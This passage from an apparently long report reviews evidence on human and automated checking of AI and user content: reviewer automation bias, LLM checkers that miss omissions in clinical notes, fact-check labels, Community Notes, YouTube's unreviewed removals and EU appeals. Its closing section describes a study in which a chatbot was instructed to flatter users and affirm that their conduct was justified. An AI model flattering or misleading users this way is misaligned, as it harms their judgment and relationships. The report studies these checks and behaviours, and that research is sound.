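The effort of correcting errors can also make reviewers accept more of them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than those who did not. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but this correlation does not show that making reviewers more sceptical would help.

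The participants were members of the public recruited online, so physicians might behave differently. But a physician reviewing a drafted reply faces a similar choice, since correcting it takes more thought and typing than approving it with one click. Hospitals could test whether physicians catch more errors when rejecting a draft is as easy as sending it.

### Possible remedies

Asking reviewers to form their own view first is one of the better-supported remedies, as the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* shows, but it does not offer complete protection. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's answer, and some still did worse on their second attempt when that answer was biased. For patient messages, writing a full reply first would also eliminate the time that AI drafts save. Asking physicians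 to note the most urgent possibility before opening the draft would be quicker and might have helped with the ketoacidosis case, but this needs testing.

Showing reviewers the AI's reasons has mixed results. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI, and that they reduce this overreliance only when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. In the study of rare blood diseases, showing physicians the AI's reasoning did not reduce the effect of biased answers. Giving reviewers evidence they can check quickly is more promising. For example, Anoki's product findings include the time and place of the supposed defect and the catalogue photo that contradicts it. But the company did not compare findings with and without this evidence, so the effect of including it is unknown.

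Operators can also plant errors, as Biro and colleagues did, to measure how many their reviewers catch. That simulation used planted errors only as a test, so it does not show that they make reviewers more careful. The timing of errors could also matter, though the evidence is indirect. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. It may therefore be better to show new reviewers some of the AI's typical mistakes at the start than to let them get used to good drafts first.

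Biro and Ratwani propose highlighting critical passages, such as the names of medicines. This could have helped with the misspelled drug, but a draft that leaves out a warning has no passage to highlight. Automatic checkers have a similar weakness. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight ways of using a language model to check AI-written clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. The checkers had to tell a correct note from a flawed copy, a task on which chance performance scores 0.5. They scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the copy contained added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it left something out. By contrast, the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught few of either.

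The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods detected 37% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of complete ones. Both methods checked notes, whereas a reply to a patient can omit a warning that appears nowhere in the patient's message. To notice that a vomiting child might have ketoacidosis, a checker would need to know which facts should prompt that warning, as well as which facts the draft left out.

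## Labels, covers and removals on social media posts

Unlike the physicians and advertising reviewers in the last section, social media users have no duty to check what they read, and many will never look at the evidence for or against a post. A platform that flags a post can label it, cover it, limit sharing, show it to fewer people or remove it. In experiments, labels reduce belief in false posts, and willingness to share them, by about a quarter. The effect of any of these actions is much harder to measure on a real platform, because companies choose which posts to restrict, and those posts already differ from the rest.

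In most of the cases below, people wrote the posts, and fact-checkers, company staff or other users flagged them.

### Fact-check labels in experiments

*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments on 14,133 people in the United States. Participants saw true and false news posts, either with no labels or with fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false ones. The warnings reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. These are relative reductions, so roughly three-quarters of the belief and sharing remained. The worked example near the start of this report assumed that a label stops 30% of flagged harm, which is reasonable if harm falls in proportion to belief.

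The labels also worked, though less well, on the people who most distrusted fact-checkers, reducing belief by 12.9% and willingness to share by 16.7%. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) lists several possible reasons. People may fear for their reputation if they share a post with a visible warning, or the label may prompt them to look again and notice other signs that the post is false. Concern for reputation would not apply to a chatbot's answer that only the user sees.

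*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) compared warnings from an AI tool, fact-checkers, the platform and other users. Each of 2,049 Facebook and Twitter users saw eight posts, half of them false. All four kinds of warning reduced trust in the false posts, and the AI tool's warnings reduced it slightly more than the others, most clearly among people who distrusted news organisations. All except the warnings from other users also significantly reduced willingness to share. The ranking is uncertain because some earlier studies found that fact-checkers' warnings worked better than an AI's. Still, people do not seem to dismiss a warning just because it comes from software.

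In all these experiments, only false posts carried warnings. The results therefore help estimate a, the share of harm a label prevents, but not d, the share of a good item's value that a mistaken label destroys.

Survey experiments have other limits. Participants must answer a question about every post, so they probably pay more attention to posts and labels than people scrolling through a feed. They also say what they would share without sharing it. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that the headlines people say they would share are also the ones that Twitter users share most. This makes surveys a reasonable guide to which headlines will spread, but a 25% fall in stated willingness to share need not mean a 25% fall in real sharing. A single session also can't show whether people stop noticing labels after months of seeing them. An advantage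 of these experiments is that researchers assigned the labels at random, so any differences between groups must be due to the labels or chance.

### The implied truth effect

Fact-checkers cannot check everything, so many false posts carry no label. Pennycook and colleagues tested whether labels on some false headlines make people more likely to believe the unlabeled ones. In their first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. For one group, half of the false headlines carried the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election.

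On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines received an average accuracy rating of 0.220 in the group that saw no labels. In the group that saw labels on some headlines, labelled false headlines averaged 0.187 and unlabelled false headlines averaged 0.229. Ratings of unlabelled true headlines were also higher in that group, at 0.542 compared with 0.530. This increase for unlabelled headlines, known as the implied truth effect, was about a third as large as the warning's effect on labelled headlines.

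The second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. It used a more noticeable label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. One group saw this stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. Another group saw the same stamps, plus "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true headlines.

| Headline | No labels | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
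| False, labelled | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unlabelled | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, labelled | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unlabelled | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

The "FALSE" stamps made people more willing to share unstamped false headlines. Sharing of false headlines still fell overall, from 29.8% to about 21%, because most of them were stamped. If the sharing rates in the table held whatever share of false headlines was stamped, about 32% would need stamps before the stamps reduced the sharing of false news overall. Pennycook and colleagues also put this threshold at about one-third.

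The threshold is probably lower on a real platform. Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News (*The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*) that the readers' inference is "perfectly rational", and the experiment's numbers support this. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unlabelled headlines were true, compared with 16 of 32 in the group without labels. The researchers also told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines.

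Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 posts in a feed are false and the platform labels ten of them. The share of unlabelled posts that are true rises only from 90% to 90.9%, so a well-informed reader would trust an unlabelled post only slightly more. The danger of misplaced trust is greater if readers overestimate how much the platform checks.

Delay is also a problem, because a false post has no label until someone checks it. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 Facebook email, according to which the company took more than three days to label an article after fact-checkers disputed it.

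Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect. The share of participants who thought unlabelled headlines had passed a check fell from 38% to 16%, and people became slightly less willing to share unlabelled headlines than they were with no labels. But willingness to share true headlines that nobody had checked also fell, from 40.9% to 35.2%. At the rates in the table, "TRUE" stamps would increase the sharing of true news overall only if they covered more than about half of it, far more than human fact-checkers could manage.

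An AI operator could mark every output that passes an automatic check, but readers may then trust the mark too much. The green mark in the Kenyan clinics carried the same risk.

### Covers that readers must click through

Readers often fail to notice a label beside an item. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (Kaiser, Wei and colleagues, 2020) compared such labels with full-page warnings that people had to click through. The study used search results, not social media posts. Forty students looked up facts on Google, and in two of four tasks the researchers attached a warning to one of the two websites that had the answer. Half the students saw a label next to the search result, and the other half saw a full-page warning after clicking the result.

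Students continued to the flagged site in 33 of 40 cases with the label and 18 of 40 with the cover. Thirteen of the 20 students in the label group did not realise they had seen a warning about disinformation. All 20 students in the cover group noticed the cover, but seven thought it was about a virus or another security threat. *Warnings That Work* (Princeton CITP, 2021), by members of the research team, argues that platforms rely too heavily on labels beside content, and that the evidence companies have released to support these labels is unconvincing.

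A larger follow-up with 238 online workers tested eight covers. People clicked through in 16% of cases. They visited a second source in 86% of tasks with a cover and 19% of tasks without one. The wording made little difference. A cover that stated only that the website was dangerous worked about as well as one that explained what disinformation is. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that people turned back mainly because continuing was a nuisance, though the follow-up did not test this directly.

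If they are right, covers will also drive people away from good content. The study gives some direct evidence of this. The flagged pages in the follow-up were real news articles that contained the correct answer, so every warning was in effect a false positive, and most people heeded it. They lost little, because other search results had the same answer. Covering a chatbot's correct answer about a medicine could do more harm. In the formula for labels, a cover probably increases both a and d, so it suits flags with high precision.

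### Donald Trump's posts in 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, Twitter used both labels and covers on a large scale, labelling about 300,000 tweets from 27 October to 11 November. The standard label on Trump's tweets described the content as "disputed and might be misleading about an election or other civic process", according to FactCheck.org's *Trump tweets flagged by Twitter for misinformation* (2020). Users could still read a labelled tweet, but Twitter prompted them to add a comment before sharing it.

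Twitter restricted 456 tweets more severely. It covered them with a warning and prevented users from liking them, replying to them or retweeting them without adding a comment. Users could still click through to read the tweets and share them with a comment. MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020) reports that 74% of the people who saw flagged tweets did so after Twitter had added the label, so about a quarter saw them without it.

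Sanderson, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Twitter flagged Donald Trump’s tweets with election misinformation*, followed 1,149 of Trump's political tweets from 1 November 2020 until Twitter suspended his account on 8 January 2021. Twitter labelled 303 of them, restricted 16, including some that it made Trump remove, and left 830 alone.

Retweets of the restricted tweets stopped almost completely once Twitter acted, usually within an hour, because Twitter had disabled the retweet button. But labelled tweets spread further and for longer than unlabelled ones. Chakradhar (2022), in *Perfect moderation does not exist*, reports similar gaps from another study of more than 1,200 Trump tweets, in which labelled tweets received about 36% more likes and 70% more retweets than unlabelled ones.

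These gaps do not show that the labels backfired, because Twitter labelled tweets that made disputed claims about the election, and those claims might have attracted more attention anyway. If these tweets would have received twice as many retweets as Trump's other tweets without labels, a label that cut their retweets by 15% would still leave them 70% ahead. The comparison with restricted tweets has the same problem, because they spread faster than the other two groups in their first hour.

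*Do Twitter Warning Labels Work?* (2020), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, examined 36,218 tweets from 3,482 accounts, mostly belonging to politicians and candidates. Trump's labelled tweets spread more than his unlabelled ones, but for everyone else the labelled tweets spread less. The labels might have worked better on other politicians' followers, or Twitter might have labelled a different kind of tweet. Twitter could have told these explanations apart by running a trial like the one in Philadelphia, with a random sample of flagged tweets left unlabelled.

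*The Impact of Twitter Labels on Misinformation Spread and User Engagement* (Papakyriakopoulos and Goodmann, 2022) used statistical methods to separate the effect of a label from the effect of the tweet's content. The researchers found that labels overall did not change how much users shared or engaged with Trump's tweets, but whether a tweet was false did. Labels whose wording or topic matched the tweet did reduce engagement, which suggests that specific warnings work better than standard ones. The study is better evidence of the labels' effect than the raw gaps in engagement, but unmeasured differences between tweets could still have affected its results.

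Retweets and likes are also weak evidence of belief, since some people who engage with labelled tweets mock or debunk them (*Misinformation Warning Labels*, 2021). The same paper cites Twitter's report that quote tweets of labelled posts fell by 29%, but this is the company's own figure and covers only one kind of sharing. Zannettou (2021), in *I Won the Election!*, found tweets labelled by mistake and questionable tweets with no label.

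#### Spread to other platforms

Sanderson and colleagues also searched for the same messages on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit. Messages that Twitter had restricted appeared there more often than those it had labelled or left alone. On Reddit, the restricted messages appeared in communities with more than five times as many followers on average. Of the three groups, they received the most engagement on Facebook but the least on Instagram.

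People may have posted the messages on other platforms in protest or because they could not share them on Twitter. The messages may also have been the most popular ones. Sanderson and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and with only 16 restricted tweets, a few very popular messages could have determined the averages. The Facebook and Instagram data came mainly from large public pages. Still, the results show that restricting the messages on one platform did not keep them from a wide audience. An operator who blocks an AI output has more control if nobody else has a copy.

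#### Asking users to comment before sharing

During the 2020 election, Twitter prompted users to add a comment before sharing any tweet, not only flagged ones. According to Twitter's *2020 election update* (2020), retweets fell by 23% and tweets with comments rose by 26%, for a net fall of 20% in sharing. These figures compare sharing over time during an extraordinary news event, so other causes may have contributed to the change.

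The prompt did not make users think much. They wrote only a single word in 45% of the additional comments, much as clinicians typed meaningless reasons to get past drug alerts. Twitter dropped the prompt in December 2020. It had probably slowed accurate tweets as well as misleading ones.

### Notes written by users

In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and began replacing it with Community Notes. According to Engadget's *Meta is entering its post-truth era on Monday*, Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, announced that the notes would appear "with no penalties attached".

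Users write the notes through a system that Meta adapted from X, formerly Twitter. One user proposes a note that adds context to a post, and others rate whether it is helpful. The platform publishes the note only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to control the labels, but it can also keep accurate notes on divisive topics from ever appearing.

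The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* reports that Meta publishes about 6% of proposed notes. It cites research on X that found 8.3% of proposed notes were published, after an average delay of 26 hours. Another analysis put the delay at almost 66 hours. In the Twitter data from 2020, an average politician's unlabelled tweet gained most of its retweets within two hours. If posts still spread about that fast, most readers will have seen a post before a note appears on it.

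Meta published about 900 notes in the first six months of the US programme. Over a similar period, it put fact-check labels on about 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union. The difference in effort is smaller than these figures suggest, because one fact-check can lead to labels on many posts that repeat the same claim. But readers see labels on posts, so the difference in coverage is still very large.

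Meta has since described Community Notes as bigger than fact-checking. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. The website may not have chosen typical posts, and users may have added notes to other false posts, but 3% is low enough to suggest serious gaps.

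There is less evidence on how notes affect readers. In Horne's experiment, warnings attributed to other users reduced trust in false posts but did not significantly reduce willingness to share them. Community notes may be more persuasive than those simple labels because they can give an explanation and a source. Professional fact-checking also seems to help. *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation* (Mündges, 2026) reports that notes on X that link to a fact-check are twice as likely to win agreement. Mündges argues for giving fact-checkers a faster route to publication, but the proposal comes from a European network of fact-checkers, who would benefit from it.

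Notes are also open to manipulation. The Decoder cites research suggesting that 5% to 20% of raters acting in bad faith can suppress helpful notes. AI makes this easier because one person can use it to run many accounts that appear to disagree.

In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, a partly independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, warned against introducing Community Notes everywhere. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, reports that the Board advised Meta to exclude repressive countries, conflict zones and places about to hold major elections, or to be very cautious there. In September, Meta began testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries. Bell (2026), in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, reports that the company suggested its work with fact-checkers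 could end. The Board asked Meta to keep both fact-checking and Community Notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide election in the US since Meta ended fact-checking there. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, found that users had added notes to politicians' posts, but that the notes were not always fact-checks. A platform that relies on volunteers has little control over which posts they examine or what kind of context they add.

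### Reduced distribution

Under Meta's old system, if fact-checkers rated a post false or misleading, Meta could label it, show it to fewer people and refuse to run it as an advertisement. A community note does not stop a post from running as an advertisement. Jahangir reports that Meta confirmed that a note also does not affect a post's distribution or the money its author earns from it.

*Reduced distribution* means that an item stays available but the platform shows it to fewer people. The music streaming service Deezer labels AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, though listeners can still play them if they look for them. Deezer flags these tracks because they are AI-generated, whether or not anything is wrong with them.

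Under the earlier formulas, if reduced distribution removes a share s of an item's audience and every viewer gains or suffers equally, its net benefit compared with release is s·(p·H − (1−p)·B), which is s times the net benefit of a block. Reduced distribution and blocking therefore have the same break-even point. A full block is better above that point and unrestricted release is better below it, so by this formula reduced distribution is never the best choice.

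But viewers do not all gain equally. Someone who searches for a particular song probably wants it more than someone who would have heard it in an automatic playlist. Reduced distribution mainly removes the less valuable plays, so it can reduce B by less than the formula implies. It works best when most of the harm comes from accidental encounters, and it does little to protect people who seek out dangerous material.

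Changing what a platform recommends may not have a large effect. During the 2020 election, Twitter stopped using likes from people a user followed to recommend tweets from accounts the user did not follow. The company found no statistically significant change in the prevalence of misinformation, and users discovered fewer new accounts and conversations. The change affected good and bad tweets alike, so it was a weaker test than removing only flagged tweets from recommendations. Twitter also kept flagged election tweets out of its recommendations, but it added labels and limits on sharing at the same time, so the separate effect of this step is unknown.

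## YouTube's removals with fewer human reviewers in 2020

Twitter and Meta left most flagged posts online, but YouTube removes videos that break its rules, normally after a person confirms that the software flagged them correctly. In March 2020, when the pandemic sent many reviewers home, YouTube let its software remove many more videos without human review. From April to June, removals nearly doubled and half of all appeals succeeded, up from a quarter in the previous three months. People rather than AI made these videos, although machine learning flagged most of them.

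### How the process changed

According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, software normally looks for videos that may break the rules and sends them to reviewers, who decide whether they do. Every quarter the reviewers clear millions of flagged videos. The software acts alone in some cases, including some spam and new copies of videos that YouTube has already judged, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*.

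News reports sometimes confuse automated flagging with automated removal. Software first flagged nearly 5.3 million of the 5.9 million videos that YouTube removed in the last quarter of 2019. Under the normal process, a reviewer would have checked many of these flagged videos, but Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period* reported that no person was involved.

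On 16 March 2020, YouTube announced that its systems would start removing some videos without human review. It warned that the systems would remove some acceptable videos and that appeals would take longer. YouTube would not issue a strike for an unreviewed removal unless it was highly confident that the video broke the rules. A strike is a formal penalty against a channel, and YouTube can close a channel that receives repeated strikes. YouTube also said that some unreviewed videos might not appear in search results or recommendations.

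YouTube chose to remove more videos and accept more mistakes. It could instead have removed only as many as its remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept its decisions accurate but left more harmful videos online.

### Removals and appeals

The table combines YouTube's 2019 figures, as reported by Android Central, with its 2020 figures, as reported by Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. The last row comes from a version of Google's *Transparency Report* online in March 2025.

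| Quarter | Removed | Appealed | Reinstated | Share of removals appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 23,000 | 1.8% | 22% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 2.7% | 25% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 2.9% | 50% |
| A later quarter | 9.5 million | 482,000 | 72,000 | 5.1% | 15% |

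The shares are approximate because creators have 30 days to appeal, so some appeals and reinstatements relate to removals from the previous quarter. YouTube corrected its appeals data in June 2020, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, but the 2019 row shows the figures as first published.

Between the first and second quarters of 2020, removals rose by 87% while reinstatements almost quadrupled. Creators appealed about the same share of removals as before, but reviewers agreed with them twice as often. The most likely explanation is that the software made more mistakes than the reviewers it replaced. Reviewers may also have become more lenient on appeals, though there is no evidence of this in YouTube's account.

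### Why reinstatements understate the mistakes

The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of the quarter's removals. The true share of wrongful removals was almost certainly higher, because creators did not appeal 97% of removals and reviewers can reject valid appeals. Some creators had posted spam and had no grounds for appeal. Others may have missed the notice, lost interest in an old video or doubted that an appeal would work. The decision to issue fewer strikes probably reduced appeals too, since creators have less reason to contest a removal that leaves their record clean.

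If the appealed videos were typical of all removals, about 5.6 million removals would have been wrong. That estimate is probably far too high, because creators with a good case are more likely to appeal. The number of wrongful removals is therefore between roughly 161,000 and 5.6 million, a range too wide to show whether the policy did more good than harm.

A platform can better estimate how accurate its software is by having people check a random sample of its decisions, whether or not anyone appealed. Google does this for the reviews and photos that users add to Google Maps. In the first half of 2025, the software's decisions matched the human verdict 88% of the time (95% confidence interval 81% to 92%), according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025).

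YouTube measures the opposite error, harmful videos that stay up, by having reviewers judge the videos in a random sample of views. In the second quarter of 2025, 14 or 15 of every 10,000 views were of videos that broke the rules. YouTube's August 2020 account of its emergency policy included no such figure, so it did not show how much harm the additional removals prevented.

### Where YouTube accepted more mistakes

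YouTube lowered its accuracy standard most for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in these areas more than tripled. The removed videos included dares, challenges and other innocently posted videos that might endanger children. Child safety became the most common reason for removal, at 33.5%, ahead of spam at 28.3%, MyJoyOnline reported.

This policy fits the earlier break-even rule for blocking. If only one flag in four is right, a block is worthwhile when the harm from a bad video is more than three times the benefit of a good one. A video that recruits for a terrorist group could easily meet that threshold, while a video with a misleading title might not. But the rule assumes that wrongly flagged videos are of average value. Google notes that algorithms cannot always distinguish terrorist propaganda from human rights footage, and footage of a war crime may be worth much more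 than that.

In September 2020 Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more reviewers because the software had removed too many acceptable videos, especially borderline ones. Mohan said that human reviewers judge harassment, hate speech and false medical claims with more nuance (Low, 2020). YouTube had said in August that it was sending returning reviewers to the areas where they would make the most difference.

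### What review costs the reviewers

In the earlier formula, c is mostly a few minutes of the reviewer's time when the item is a product advertisement. For a video of a murder or of child abuse, c also includes the effect of watching it on the reviewer.

In 2019, according to MIT Technology Review, The Verge described severe mental health problems among Facebook's moderators, and The Washington Post found similar suffering among YouTube's. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle *Scola v. Facebook*, a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement covered more than 10,000 current and former moderators. The press investigations and the settlement don't establish how common such illness is, because journalists seek out people who have been affected and a company may settle a claim without accepting it. They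 are still strong reasons to treat psychological harm as a real drawback of human review.

Google says it advises employees who review disturbing material on how long to spend on it each day, trains new staff on its psychological effects, and provides counselling that continues for a year after an employee leaves. Many reviewers work for contractors, though, and Google says only that those companies should offer mental health support.

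In a 2019 study, Google researchers also tested changes to the images themselves. Showing violent and extremist images in black and white reduced their emotional impact on reviewers, and Google then added this option to its review tools. Reviewers found full blurring, which the study also tested, difficult to work with. Greyscale is easy to apply and to turn off when colour matters. It softens the experience of watching a killing, but the reviewer still learns what happened.

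Software protects reviewers more completely when it can remove an item without human review. Google computes a digital fingerprint of each known video of child sexual abuse and automatically removes new copies, so reviewers don't have to watch the same abuse again. This works only for material that somebody has already identified. For new material, the categories in which a missed item does the most harm are often the ones that hurt reviewers most, so both H and c favour automatic removal. But good reporting on atrocities is also most at risk of being wrongly removed in those categories.

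Users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 720,000 hours a day. In June 2025 YouTube had the equivalent of just over 8,600 full-time moderators, down from more than 10,000 at the start of the pandemic (Tubefilter, 2020). To watch everything, each moderator would have to view about 84 hours of video a day, so people can review only what software or users select for them.

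### The European rule on complaints

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets platforms remove content automatically but requires human involvement if the user complains. The same applies to account suspensions and reduced distribution. Under Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint shows that the decision was wrong. The platform may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

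This is weaker than mandatory human review because the item comes down before anyone looks at it, and the platform owes a human decision only to users who ask for one. The wording also allows software to handle much of a complaint. A reviewer who sees the software's decision and a recommendation to uphold it may agree, as many physicians did with faulty AI drafts. YouTube sends an appeal to a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision, which helps if that reviewer also looks at the video before seeing the earlier decision.

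A complaint is more useful if the user can explain what the platform misunderstood. The European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals system did not let users explain themselves or add evidence, according to Slaughter and May. Meta denies breaking the law.

A user who loses an appeal can go to an independent dispute body, but its decisions do not bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, such bodies decided 12 YouTube disputes on their merits, all against the company, after a median of 151 days. Google reported implementing none of those decisions.

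### Review before removal or on appeal?

The earlier worked example shows what platforms gain and lose by reviewing blocked outputs only after an appeal. The system flags 670 outputs, of which 180 are harmful and 490 are acceptable. Suppose it blocks them all and people appeal 5% of the blocks, close to YouTube's recent rate. As before, reviewers restore 90% of the acceptable outputs they see and 40% of the harmful ones.

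| | Review before removal | Block, then review on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items stopped | 108 | 176 |
| Acceptable items withheld | 49 | 468 |
| Reviewers' time | about 22 hours | about 1 hour |

Appeals save nearly all the reviewers' time but restore only 22 of the 490 acceptable items. Because so few people appeal, the result is almost the same as blocking without appeals, and the point at which blocking becomes better than prior review barely changes.

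The calculation assumes that all owners are equally likely to appeal. If owners of acceptable items appeal more often than others, more of those items are restored for the same amount of reviewing work. Platforms can encourage this pattern. *AppealMod* (Atreja et al., 2023) reports a test in a large Reddit community, where a system asked banned users for more information before a moderator read their appeals. Moderators read only about 30% of the appeals and granted about as many as in a control group. However, extra steps could also discourage people who have a good case but little time or confidence.

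Prior review also protects people less on social media than with a chatbot's reply, because a post is often already public while it waits for a reviewer. YouTube's decision to keep some unreviewed videos out of recommendations reduces the harm during the wait.

Appeals also mainly correct wrongful restrictions rather than missed violations. Of the 489,532 complaints YouTube received from EU users in the first half of 2025, only 5,782 (1.2%) objected to its refusal to remove something. Creators know when a platform has removed their video, but people harmed by a video that stayed up may never learn that a flagger missed it.

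### How often platforms reverse their decisions

People who do appeal often win, according to recent official figures. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that EU users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Independent bodies overturned 52% of the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok cases they closed in the first half of 2025.

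Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up figures from the platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million decisions, fully or in part. TikTok reversed 46.2%, Snapchat 11.8% and the shopping site SHEIN 93.5%.

A platform's reversal rate depends on who appeals, what they appeal against and sometimes new information from the user, so it is not the same as its error rate. YouTube reversed 56% of the EU complaints it decided in the first half of 2025, but most of those reversals concerned limits on advertising income. The 15% success rate in the earlier table is a better guide for removals under its general rules.

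Reversals are more informative when compared with a platform's other claims. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions were correct. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) lists about 259 million actions that TikTok took on its own initiative in the EU in the second half of 2025. An error rate of 2.4% would mean about 6.2 million mistakes. But TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions on appeal in the same period, and many users with good cases presumably never appealed.

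Some of those complaints may have concerned older decisions or types of action outside the 259 million, and TikTok may have measured accuracy on only some of its content. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile unless the software's accuracy was below TikTok's figure of 97.6%. Appeals can therefore help check a flagger's claimed precision.

### Software and people in 2026

TikTok now relies on automatic removal more heavily than YouTube did in 2020, judging by YouTube's reports. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, and software removed 94.1% of them without human review, according to Drecksler (2026). TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. If those moderators had had to review every upload before it was removed, each would have had about 28,000 to check in six months, or more than 200 per working day, plus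 the flagged uploads that turned out to be acceptable.

Handling complaints is more manageable. TikTok's 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025 came to about 34 per moderator per working day. At two minutes each, those would take a little over an hour, though moderators also have other work and some cases need much longer.

YouTube says it still uses both software and human reviewers. The software detects most violations and sends many to reviewers, but it also removes or restricts some videos on its own. Reviewers' decisions help train the software, so a platform that cuts human review too far also loses a way to find and correct the software's mistakes.

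Other platforms' practices are harder to establish. Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports of eight large platforms with the public database in which those platforms must record each moderation decision. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X recorded that it made nearly all of its decisions manually, and almost all of them on the day the user posted the content, a combination the researchers consider implausible.

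The platforms' accuracy figures can also be misleading. Facebook reported 96% precision and accuracy that rounded to 100%, but its software caught only 52% of the content it should have. Accuracy can be this high because the vast majority of posts are harmless, so software that flags very little will still classify most posts correctly. YouTube reported that its software caught 0.15% of bad user content but 99.96% of bad advertisements. Trujillo and colleagues question whether those two figures are comparable, and a gap that large more likely reflects a difference in measurement than in the software.

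## Warning banners on chatbots

YouTube's software judged each video separately, but the most common warning on a chatbot is a standing notice that appears with every answer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Most trials have found that such notices do not change what people do with the answers. In a 2026 experiment, warnings that a chatbot flatters its users made people trust it slightly less, but did not reliably change how they judged their own behaviour. Warnings on particular answers or passages have had more effect, though some also made people doubt correct answers. In all these cases, the text people were warned about came from an AI or was presented as an AI's work.

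### A chatbot that takes the user's side

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning protects people from it. The 2,610 participants had all been in a dispute similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. Each discussed their own dispute with a chatbot, which replied eight times. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and not to suggest steps such as apologising unless the user asked about them.

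The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no banner or one of three, which stayed above the chat throughout:

- The plain notice read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy warning identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact warning repeated the sycophancy warning and added that this behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

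Participants then rated the chatbot and judged whether they had been in the right. They also rated three statements about repairing the conflict, such as "I should apologize for what happened."

The study reports its results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. A *d* of −0.18 means the average rating with the banner was 0.18 standard deviations lower than without it. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating with the banner would fall at about the 43rd percentile of ratings without it.

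| Rating, compared with no banner | Plain notice | Sycophancy warning | Impact warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its objectivity | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
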